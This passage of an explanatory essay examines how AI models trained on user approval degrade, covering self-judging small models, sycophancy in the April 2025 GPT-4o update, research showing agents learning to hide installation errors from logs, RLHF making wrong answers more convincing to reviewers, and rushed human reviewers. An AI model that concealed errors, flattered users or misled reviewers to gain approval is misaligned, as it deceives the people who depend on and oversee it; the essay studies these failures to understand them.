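Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users complain when they don't get what they need. This argument is convincing for broken calls and needless questions, which leave the work undone, but less so for faults that users enjoy, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

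Longer tasks also make it harder to learn from a single reaction, because the user may be judging hundreds of steps at once. Cursor added training with targeted text feedback for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026.

### Small models that trained every night

Companies rarely publish what happens when such a loop fails. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran 127 simulations, called "lives", of small models that worked by day and trained at night. Most lives lasted 14 days, and some a year. The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

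Each day, the model received 30 shopping requests, such as one for men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60. It searched the shop and tried to buy a suitable product, and a simulated user reacted. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to become lessons. At night, fine-tuning on the lessons changed a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and the updated model was used the next day. An exam on 50 other requests scored how well the model's purchases matched them, from 0 to 100.

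The first experiment compared four judges with a model that never trained. There were five lives for each, although one crashed:

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome, from the benchmark | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own review of its attempt | 27 |
| The model's own review, with the user's words | 23 |
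| No training | 14 |

Models that judged themselves improved quickly, then declined. Kongsilp also ran five new lives for a full year, with the model reviewing its own attempts and receiving the user's words. Their average score started at 15, peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A model that learned from the true outcome ended the year at 61. Changing the adapter's design did not prevent the decline.

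Almost all the learning was in one simple skill, completing a purchase. Before training, the models bought something in 19% of exam tasks. When they were judged by the true outcome, they did so in 99% by day 14, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before. Models that collapsed had mostly stopped buying anything. The results may therefore not apply to subtler skills, such as writing a good letter.

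### When thanks counted as success

Kongsilp next used a separate model as the judge. It was given the request and the user's reaction, but not the shopping model's actions. The judge's weights stayed fixed, so training the shopping model could not change it. With a user who reacted plainly to each result, shopping models trained this way reached an average of 40 by day 14, compared with 16 for models that used the user's words to judge themselves.

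A second version of the judge scored the reactions of a more realistic user, who was sometimes vague or polite about failures. In one case, the model had bought nothing, but the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this reaction its top score, so the model trained on the failed attempt. Three of the five lives trained on one to three such attempts on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

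Simple arithmetic helps explain why they could not recover. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes the judge accepts, and b the share of failures it accepts. The share of failures among the lessons is then

(1 − s)b / [sa + (1 − s)b]

Suppose the judge accepts 50% of successful attempts and 5% of failed ones as training examples. If 60% of attempts succeed, about 6% of the examples are failures. That share rises to 36% if 15% succeed, and to 83% if 2% succeed. The same judge therefore gives a weak model much worse examples than it gives a good one, and once a model has stopped buying, nearly all of its examples are failures.

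The third version of the judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and gave a score only if it was. In a test on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

Four of the five lives with this judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to those that learned from the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They had about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for models that learned from the true outcome. Too few lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp did not test this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

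Across 97 of the 14-day lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to finish with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score). Excluding the lives that learned from the true outcome weakened the correlation to −0.61. Kongsilp notes that the result is partly circular, since a collapsed model produces more failures to learn from.

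The first night is stronger evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

The comparison between judges has some weaknesses. Models trained with any judge except the true outcome could retry a rejected attempt and train on the difference, which may have affected their results. Kongsilp also designed the simulated shopper, and built the third judge after seeing how the second had failed. The third judge's instructions included an example almost identical to one of the give-ups.

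### Customers who cannot see the result

The shopper always reacted to the real outcome of the purchase, but the customer in Kongsilp's last experiment saw only the conversation. That experiment used τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which the agent might have to cancel a flight or exchange an order. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, and the benchmark checked the company's database to see whether the agent had succeeded.

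The judge generally interpreted these customers' reactions correctly, but the customers did not know what had happened. In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent failed, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. The judge accepted the conversation as a lesson with 99% confidence. Of the 444 conversations it accepted in this experiment, only 89 had succeeded. In the other 80%, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

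Kongsilp ran Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B through three 30-day runs with each source of feedback. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from customers' reactions, the share of exam tasks it completed fell from 23% to 4%. On airline tasks, the share fell from 25% to 2%, while models that learned from the true outcome improved from 28% to 35%.

Even when the true outcome was the judge, so that the lessons were correct, the larger model's total score fell from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its score on telephone problems, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Learning only from successes may therefore narrow a model towards what it already does well. The smaller model's total score also fell, whichever judge was used.

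With only three lives per group, the overall difference between the judges could be due to chance. The experiment also had no untrained group. The models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may judge their work better and lose less when they learn from a bad example. Real customers may also be less polite than simulated ones. But even with larger models and less polite customers, a judge that reads only reactions couldn't detect a failure the customer doesn't know about.

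### Why some loops improve and others decay

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that avoids this problem in customer service for the Chinese company Meituan's food-delivery business. A separate, more powerful model inspects conversations together with records of what the customer service agent did, instead of treating customers' thanks as proof of success. A further review confirms each failure, and the system then works out whether the agent or something else, such as a faulty tool, was responsible.

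If the agent was at fault, the system finds the agent's first wrong decision and prepares a checked correction. It then trains the agent by self-distillation, giving the teacher the diagnosis and correction as extra input. Before release, each new version must pass tests in a simulator, where a refund counts only if the software actually issued it. The new version must do at least as well overall as the current one. It then serves some real customers for comparison, and a person approves the release.

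Over five rounds, the share of the model's conversations with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The rate for GPT-5.4, the model it was replacing, was 4.60%. The same inspection process helped to choose the training material and grade the results, so the model may partly have learned to pass the inspection. Other measures improved less dramatically: success in the simulator rose from 93.0% to 94.1%, and customer satisfaction went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4 to 1.7 above it. All these figures come from a company reporting on its own product.

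The training method also mattered. When Jiang and colleagues used preference learning on the same corrections, the model began handing customers to human staff immediately and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Cursor found a similar tendency to avoid acting.

The loops that improved also had protection against bad updates. Cursor and Meituan test each version before release and can keep the old one. Kongsilp's models began each day with the previous night's weights, regardless of the exam results. Restoring the earlier weights would probably have prevented the collapse in the lives that failed on the first night, but knowing when to restore them would have required a test based on true outcomes.

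The amount of data also matters. A single misread reaction has little effect among the billions of tokens in one of Cursor's updates, but it could be most of what Kongsilp's models learned on their first night. More data helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not when users regularly thank the model for the same kind of failure, because those errors push training in the same direction.

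Later actions can reveal what a user did not know at first. Kongsilp suggests learning from events such as returned products and cancelled bookings. If the officer thanks the chatbot for a letter containing the £84,000 and sends donors a correction a month later, the correction is better evidence of the letter's quality than the thanks. To use it, the system would need a record of the correction linked to the original letter.

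## Does a reviewer's approval show that the result is right?

A reviewer's approval shows that a result is right only if the reviewer could see what mattered and judge it. Feedback pushes a model towards output that reviewers approve of, including output they can't check, so reviewers can come to approve of its output more often without it becoming more accurate.

### What a reviewer can judge

On matters of taste, approval is about the best evidence available. If the charity officer wants a letter that sounds like her, nobody can judge better than she can whether it does. Her approval is also strong evidence when she can test the result, for instance by comparing the total with her accounts. Christiano and colleagues could use people's choices between video clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip because anyone can see whether a robot has turned over and landed.

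Other faults are commonly out of a reviewer's sight:

- Omissions. The letter may fail to mention that the shelter it raised money for has since closed, and nothing in the text marks the gap.
- Facts the reviewer doesn't know. The letter may promise donors a tax refund that some of them can't claim.
- Later consequences. The officer approves the letter before any donor has read it, so she can't know whether it will make them give again.
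- Effects on other people, such as the family whose story the letter tells.

The simulated customers who thanked an agent for bookings it had failed to cancel were in this position.

Approval can become more common as it becomes less informative. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that a reviewer approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. She approves 60% of all answers, and two-thirds of those are right. Now suppose the model learns to argue more convincingly without becoming more accurate, so that she approves 65% of the wrong answers. Her approval rate rises to 72.5%, but only about 55% of the answers she approves are right.

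### How hiding an error can earn approval

People often rate work they have only partly seen. A ChatGPT user, for example, can rate an answer without having read the web pages the model used to write it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches a model in such cases.

In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the reviewer sees only a log. The agent can run the installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add a command that discards error messages. The log shows a successful installation either way. If the log contains nothing about the software, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

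The following values are invented for illustration. A hidden failure is slightly worse for the user than an open one, because the user doesn't know there is something to fix.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success | 6 | 6 |
| Installation failed, error shown | An error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −1 |
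| Agent did not try | Nothing | 0 | −1 |

When the log shows nothing, the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure (a value of −5) and an 80% chance that it did not try (a value of 0). Her estimate is therefore 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.

If the reviewer compares the two failed installations, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of σ(−1 − (−4)) = σ(3), or about 95%, that she will prefer the one with the hidden error. If she could see everything, the probability would be σ(−5 − (−4)) = σ(−1), or about 27%.

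Suppose half of all installations succeed. An agent that shows its errors is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 on average, which is also the reviewer's estimate. An agent that hides them is worth 0.5, but she estimates its value at 2.5. Training on her choices will therefore teach the agent to hide errors. As with Composer's invalid tool calls, the agent can learn this without planning to.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent looks better because reviewers overestimate it more. In this example, the agent has no incentive to hide an error if the reviewer is suspicious enough to think that a log showing no error hides a failure more than 80% of the time.

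A suspicious reviewer can cause a different problem. In a second example, the log is normally empty when an installation succeeds, but the agent can choose to produce a long one that the user would rather not read. If the reviewer distrusts an empty log, the agent learns to produce the long one to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

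They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to reviewers is not the best behaviour, a model that learns perfectly from the reviewers will show at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the reviewer.

A training system can do better if it accounts for what the reviewer could not see. In four small simulated tests, this approach found the best behaviour three times, though the researchers attributed one of those to luck. Ordinary training never found it. But the system needed an exact model of the reviewer's beliefs, which no company has for its users. Some feedback also fits several explanations, however accurate that model is. Showing the reviewer the errors is usually more practical.

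These examples prove that an incentive exists in simple cases. They don't show how often real models respond to it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of user approval in a real product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the new version within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

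Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was mainly about tone and style, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it sided with the users.

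The release reached everyone by Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. It is clearer that the user trial failed, because people who tried the new version approved of it despite a fault that OpenAI recognised after two days of general use. One likely reason is that support for a rash decision feels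 helpful at the time, and the user learns only later whether the decision was a mistake.

OpenAI said it would let problems such as sycophancy block a release even when user tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to expert testers, and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to comment on new versions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually discover that they got bad advice, but users who never find out can stay satisfied indefinitely.

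### Sycophancy in newer models

More recent measurements suggest that accuracy can still cost a model approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested how often it agreed with opinions that users had stated. They also tested how accurately it answered factual questions while a user kept arguing for a different answer. Three of the versions scored as follows:

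| Instructions to the model | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions or a more mildly agreeable one. Another 198 people used one of the four versions to get comments on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They also trusted it less than the version with no special instructions. But the versions did not differ significantly in the quality of the final emails or in how often people changed their opinions.

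The agreeable versions did not get significantly better ratings than the model with no instructions, but reducing the model's usual flattery lowered approval.

The accuracy scores came from separate tests, while participants discussed policies that have no agreed right answer or asked for advice on emails, so the study doesn't show that people preferred false answers. The instructions may also have made the accurate version blunter than necessary, although they also required it to be respectful. Still, a company that chose between these versions by user ratings would reject the one that best defended a correct answer.

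Ratings are not the only source of sycophancy, and may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

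Removing user ratings from training would therefore not remove sycophancy. But these models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and learned from prepared preference datasets, so the results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation, which concerned a new signal from users of a live product.

Sycophancy can also harm people who give no feedback, such as the other person in a quarrel. Naveed and Fain cite earlier experiments in which sycophantic AI made people in personal conflicts more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

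### Too much training on a learned score

In RLHF, the reward model's predictions of people's approval can also become less accurate, because training favors outputs that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models to predict those choices. Next, they optimised a language model's answers for the small models' scores and scored the same answers with the large model. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, even as the small models' scores kept rising, a pattern called over-optimisation.

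It can happen even without changing the language model's weights. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The large model's score for the chosen answers followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α reflects how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and β how quickly errors in the predicted score undo the gain. The distance d measures how far the selected answers differ from what the model normally writes. For best-of-n sampling, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

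If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the score R peaks at 1.25 when d = α/2β = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers raises d to about 3.16 but lowers R to 1.16, because with more answers to choose from, the system more often picks ones that the reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with the formula R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Larger reward models and more judgments delayed or reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 judgments did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one used for InstructGPT, worked no better in this experiment than stopping training early. Direct preference optimization has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that its decline follows nearly the same curve,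 and that correcting for a bias towards long answers did not prevent the decline.

The 2022 experiment used the large reward model's scores as the ground truth, so it measured only how far a learned score can drift from the judgments it is trained to predict. Human reviewers' judgments can also be wrong.

### Can training teach a model to mislead reviewers?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder to detect. They trained two small models of the time, one to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. Forty-five reviewers judged work the models produced before and after RLHF. The reviewers had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

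After training, the reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, but the share that was correct barely rose. On tasks that a model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that reviewers approved rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task and from 47% to 70% in another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the reviewers' tests, but failed more thorough ones. A pilot study had found that reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This helps explain the result, because the model learned to pass the kind of test a reviewer was likely to write.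 When the researchers rewarded models for being correct in a further experiment, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled reviewers far less often.

Later work has disputed how much the study shows about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that it cut the reading texts very short. In about 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the text at all. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the language model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

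Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the reading experiment with the full texts, a newer model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy now rose during training, from 49% to 72% according to the article's main text and from 36% to 70% according to its appendix. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The short texts therefore explain much of the original result, but the older model or the lack of reasoning also played a part.

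The critics did not repeat the test with human reviewers or rerun the programming experiment. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming tasks. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from Wen's team, the critics still say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect on programs. Wen's team replied that many companies have to shorten texts to save computing power, and that real reviewers don't have time to check long documents.

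The criticism makes the 2024 study weak evidence about how often normal training produces misleading models. The two sets of results are still consistent, since approval and accuracy diverged when the reward model had no text to check the answers against, and accuracy improved when it had one. Chandna and colleagues also accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

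### Errors in plain sight

Reviewers can also approve visible errors. Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, studied journalists who used an AI tool to turn news articles into scripts for short social media videos. Two professional television journalists made three videos each. A researcher acting as their editor found six major and eight minor problems, and attributed four of the major and five of the minor ones to the AI.

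The journalists had spoken these lines on camera, so they can't have skipped them. In one script, a character offered to start "training my own railings". When the editor asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The editor thought such errors should have been glaring. Wang and colleagues suggest that the journalists, though experts in journalism, deferred to the AI because this kind of video was new to them.

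Another script had a character from the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, explain a scam. The editor realised that many younger viewers would not know what the organisation was, which the AI had not allowed for.

Two journalists and six videos are a very small sample, and the editor's judgment was the only standard. The study also doesn't show what share of the AI's errors the journalists missed. They reported rewriting about half of each script, so they probably caught many. A longer part of the study, in which five student journalists made 26 videos, showed a similar pattern. The editor attributed 11 of the 15 major problems and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the AI. The two professional journalists learned quickly from the editor's criticism, and their third videos needed no changes.

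### Feedback after the outcome is known

Some of these problems shrink if people give feedback after they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* by training small language models to advise shoppers. In one version of the training, a simulated shopper judged the advice immediately. In the other, the shopper first decided whether to buy something, found out whether the purchase met their needs, and then judged the advice. A larger language model played the shopper and simulated the outcome.

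Chatbots trained on immediate judgments learned to exaggerate. In one case, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three models had it. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly told the shopper that none did.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met a requirement they had been given, and buyers could then return the product. The average results were:

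| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. The first ratings were almost identical, so they did not show that one chatbot's advice was much worse.

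Immediate feedback depends on what the shopper expects to happen, and a chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. If the shopper gives feedback after seeing a simulated outcome, exaggerating no longer helps, because that outcome does not depend on the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate.

The purchases were part of an experiment, and each had one clear requirement that participants could check at once. People who bought nothing got no further information, so their second rating could not show that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Outside an experiment, outcomes often take longer to appear and are harder to interpret. The officer may have to wait until the next winter appeal to find out whether her donors give again, and their decisions will depend on much besides her letter.

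## What happens when reviewers are rushed?

Rushed reviewers tend to fix what they notice on a quick read and accept everything else. A system that learns from their edits then treats the errors they missed as approved work. In one simulation, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty replies an AI had drafted for them. Showing reviewers the relevant source passages has helped them check faster, but AI-written explanations made them miss more errors.

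### How missed errors become good examples

Suppose the charity officer has ten minutes to approve a letter before the printer's deadline. She has to open the accounts to check the total and look up the rules to check a sentence about tax refunds, but she can approve the letter with one click. The letter looks ready to print even if it contains errors, because a language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. She rewrites a stiff greeting, which she can spot at a glance, and approves the rest without checking the total or the tax rules.

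If a rushed reviewer changes a letter's greeting but misses a wrong total, the system receives the edited letter with no record of which sentences she checked. Supervised fine-tuning on that letter would reinforce the wrong total along with the new greeting. Training on a preference pair of the original and edited letters would do less harm, because both contain the same total.

How much harm hurry does depends on the detection rate, the share of real errors that a reviewer notices. Suppose that 10 of 100 drafts contain an error, and that neither of two reviewers ever rejects a good draft:

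| | Reviewer who detects 80% | Reviewer who detects 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 8 | 3 |
| Errors passed | 2 | 7 |
| Drafts accepted unchanged | 92 | 97 |
| Share of those that contain an error | 2.2% | 7.2% |

If accepted drafts enter a memory or a training set as good examples, the hurried reviewer supplies more than three times as many faulty examples as an unhurried one, and fewer than half as many corrections. The model also appears to do better with her because she accepts 97% of its drafts unchanged. If a company judged its model by acceptance rate, the model would appear to improve whenever its users got busier.

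If the model improved until only 5 in 100 drafts contained an error, the hurried reviewer's share would fall to 3.6%, still worse than the careful reviewer's 2.2% with the weaker model. Hurried edits also mean a small γ in the lemma by Misra and colleagues, so the lemma guarantees only very slow progress.

### Estimates against the clock

Wen and colleagues gave all reviewers the same time limit for each kind of task, so their experiment couldn't isolate the limit's effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did vary the time in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test.

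The experts first made their estimates alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers measured how far each expert had moved towards the AI:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − own| + |final − AI|)

An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI's 40% and then answered 30% would score 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its number.

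Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The p-value was 0.017, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the countdown had no effect. But the effect was modest; for the expert in the example, the countdown would move the final answer from 29.6% to 30.8%.

The researchers sorted the experts into four bands by experience, from under five years of practice to over 15, and reliance fell by about 0.06 from each band to the next. Only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

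In 38 of the 560 judgments made with the AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer about whether the sample passed the 25% threshold for one genetic test. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors averaged 27.8 percentage points from the truth under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but they varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

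Relying on the AI was still sensible overall. With the countdown, the experts' average error was 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI. Without the countdown, it was 13.6 alone and 11.7 with the AI. So the AI helped more when time was short, even though about half of its predictions contained substantial errors.

The experiment concerned numerical estimates, not prose. A pathologist can move an estimate partway towards a doubtful number, but the officer has to print either £48,000 or £84,000. Time pressure in a hospital also usually comes from a long queue of cases rather than a countdown.

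Extra time doesn't always lead to better work. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to write an essay recommending a decision on a civic question, based on a set of documents, some less trustworthy than others. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot from the start, while others got it only near the end or not at all.

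With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, they wrote worse ones and remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began alone, but barely improved those of people who started with the chatbot. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so they probably didn't notice the effect. Participants were writing essays rather than approving them, but the results suggest that giving reviewers more time may achieve little if they start from the AI's version and never form their own view.

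### Doctors checking AI drafts

Doctors who use AI drafts to answer patients' messages are closer to the officer's position. Biro and colleagues simulated this work in a 2025 study, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

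Each of the four faulty drafts was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of them, close to the rate for the hurried reviewer in the example above, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. The summary describes no comparison group with more time, so the result shows that physicians can miss most errors in a plausible draft but doesn't establish that hurry was the reason.

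Doctors in real clinics rely on such drafts less than this might suggest. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, most of them using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In three trials within working record systems, staff used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one of these trials, they sent only 2.6% with little or no editing.

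In another trial, physicians tended to keep a draft's pleasantries and make substantive changes to the rest, rather than fixing only the surface. They also spent longer reading and saved no time replying. Errors in a draft matter a great deal if a doctor accepts it without reading closely, because they can mislead the patient. In a simulation with cancer doctors, about 7% of unedited drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

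Physicians detected an error more reliably in a study of emergency discharge notes, which record what happened during a patient's visit. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand, then edited AI drafts for the same cases an hour later. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds when writing by hand to 32 seconds when editing.

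The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one fabricated treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. That fits the finding that experienced pathologists relied less on AI, but it is only one error and one physician. All six had also written about the same patients an hour earlier, so they knew the cases better than a doctor who reads a draft without having just worked on the case.

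Six of the drafts left something out. The physicians' handwritten notes omitted the same item in 21 of 36 cases, and the researchers think this suggests that most of these details were not critical. They compared the omissions only with those notes, so the audit doesn't show whether anyone restored the missing details while editing.

Hurried reviewers are probably most likely to miss omissions. *For the record*, a review of software that turns recorded consultations into clinical notes, points out that recognising what is absent can be harder than correcting what is there. It also reports that human review of notes produced by speech recognition reduced the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation with the newer software, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

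Quick editing can also remove good material. Specialists who didn't know how each note had been written rated Song's edited notes as more concise than the unedited AI drafts, but slightly less complete (4.23 versus 4.34 out of 5) and slightly less correct (4.38 versus 4.45). The specialists saw each AI draft six times, and the differences in completeness and correctness were not significant in an analysis of only their first ratings.

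### Work that looks finished

People may check less when the output looks complete, even if they have plenty of time. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index found that people refined earlier answers in 85.7% of conversations. Users who did this were 5.6 times as likely as other users to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context.

Users gave Claude more direction but scrutinized its work less when it produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool, as it did in about 12% of the 9,830 conversations. The share of users who clarified their goal was 14.7 percentage points higher than in other conversations, and the share who refined the result was 9.7 points higher. But the share who identified missing context was 5.2 points lower, the share who checked facts 3.7 points lower, and the share who questioned the reasoning 3.1 points lower.

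Anthropic suggests that a polished result may seem to need no further questions, but also offers two other explanations. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an app's layout. Or users may check the result where Anthropic can't see it, by running the program or showing the document to a colleague. If the officer compared the letter with her accounts on paper, the index would count her as not having checked. The differences are fairly small, and the study did not measure how much time people had or whether the artifacts contained errors. It shows that people can request many changes without much visible checking.

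### How much checking is worth the time?

Thorough checking uses up much of the time that AI saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Human experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. If experts review every output, they can work at most about 3.6 times as fast, even if they never find an error. To go faster, they must review more quickly or less often.

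Lijo argues that measurements of time saved should also account for the harm done by errors that get through. He takes his title from the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

His model treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

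where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. In his main example, κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error costs 10 minutes, and an error that gets through costs ten hours to put right later. Applied to the 100 drafts above, of which 10 contain an error, these values give the following totals:

| Checking time per draft | Errors passed | Hours spent checking and repairing | Hours lost to missed errors | Total hours |
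|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.8 minutes | 7 | 3.5 | 70 | 73.5 |
| 8 minutes | 2 | 14.7 | 20 | 34.7 |
| 12.3 minutes | 0.8 | 22.1 | 8.5 | 30.6 |
| 30 minutes | 0.02 | 51.7 | 0.2 | 51.9 |

The second and third rows show the reviewers who detect 30% and 80% of errors. The hurried reviewer saves about 11 hours of her own time but causes 50 hours of extra work later, often for someone else. Partial checking is still better than none, because reviewers find the most errors per minute at the start. Half an hour per draft is too long, since the extra checking takes more time than it saves by catching a few more errors.

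The best checking time in this model is

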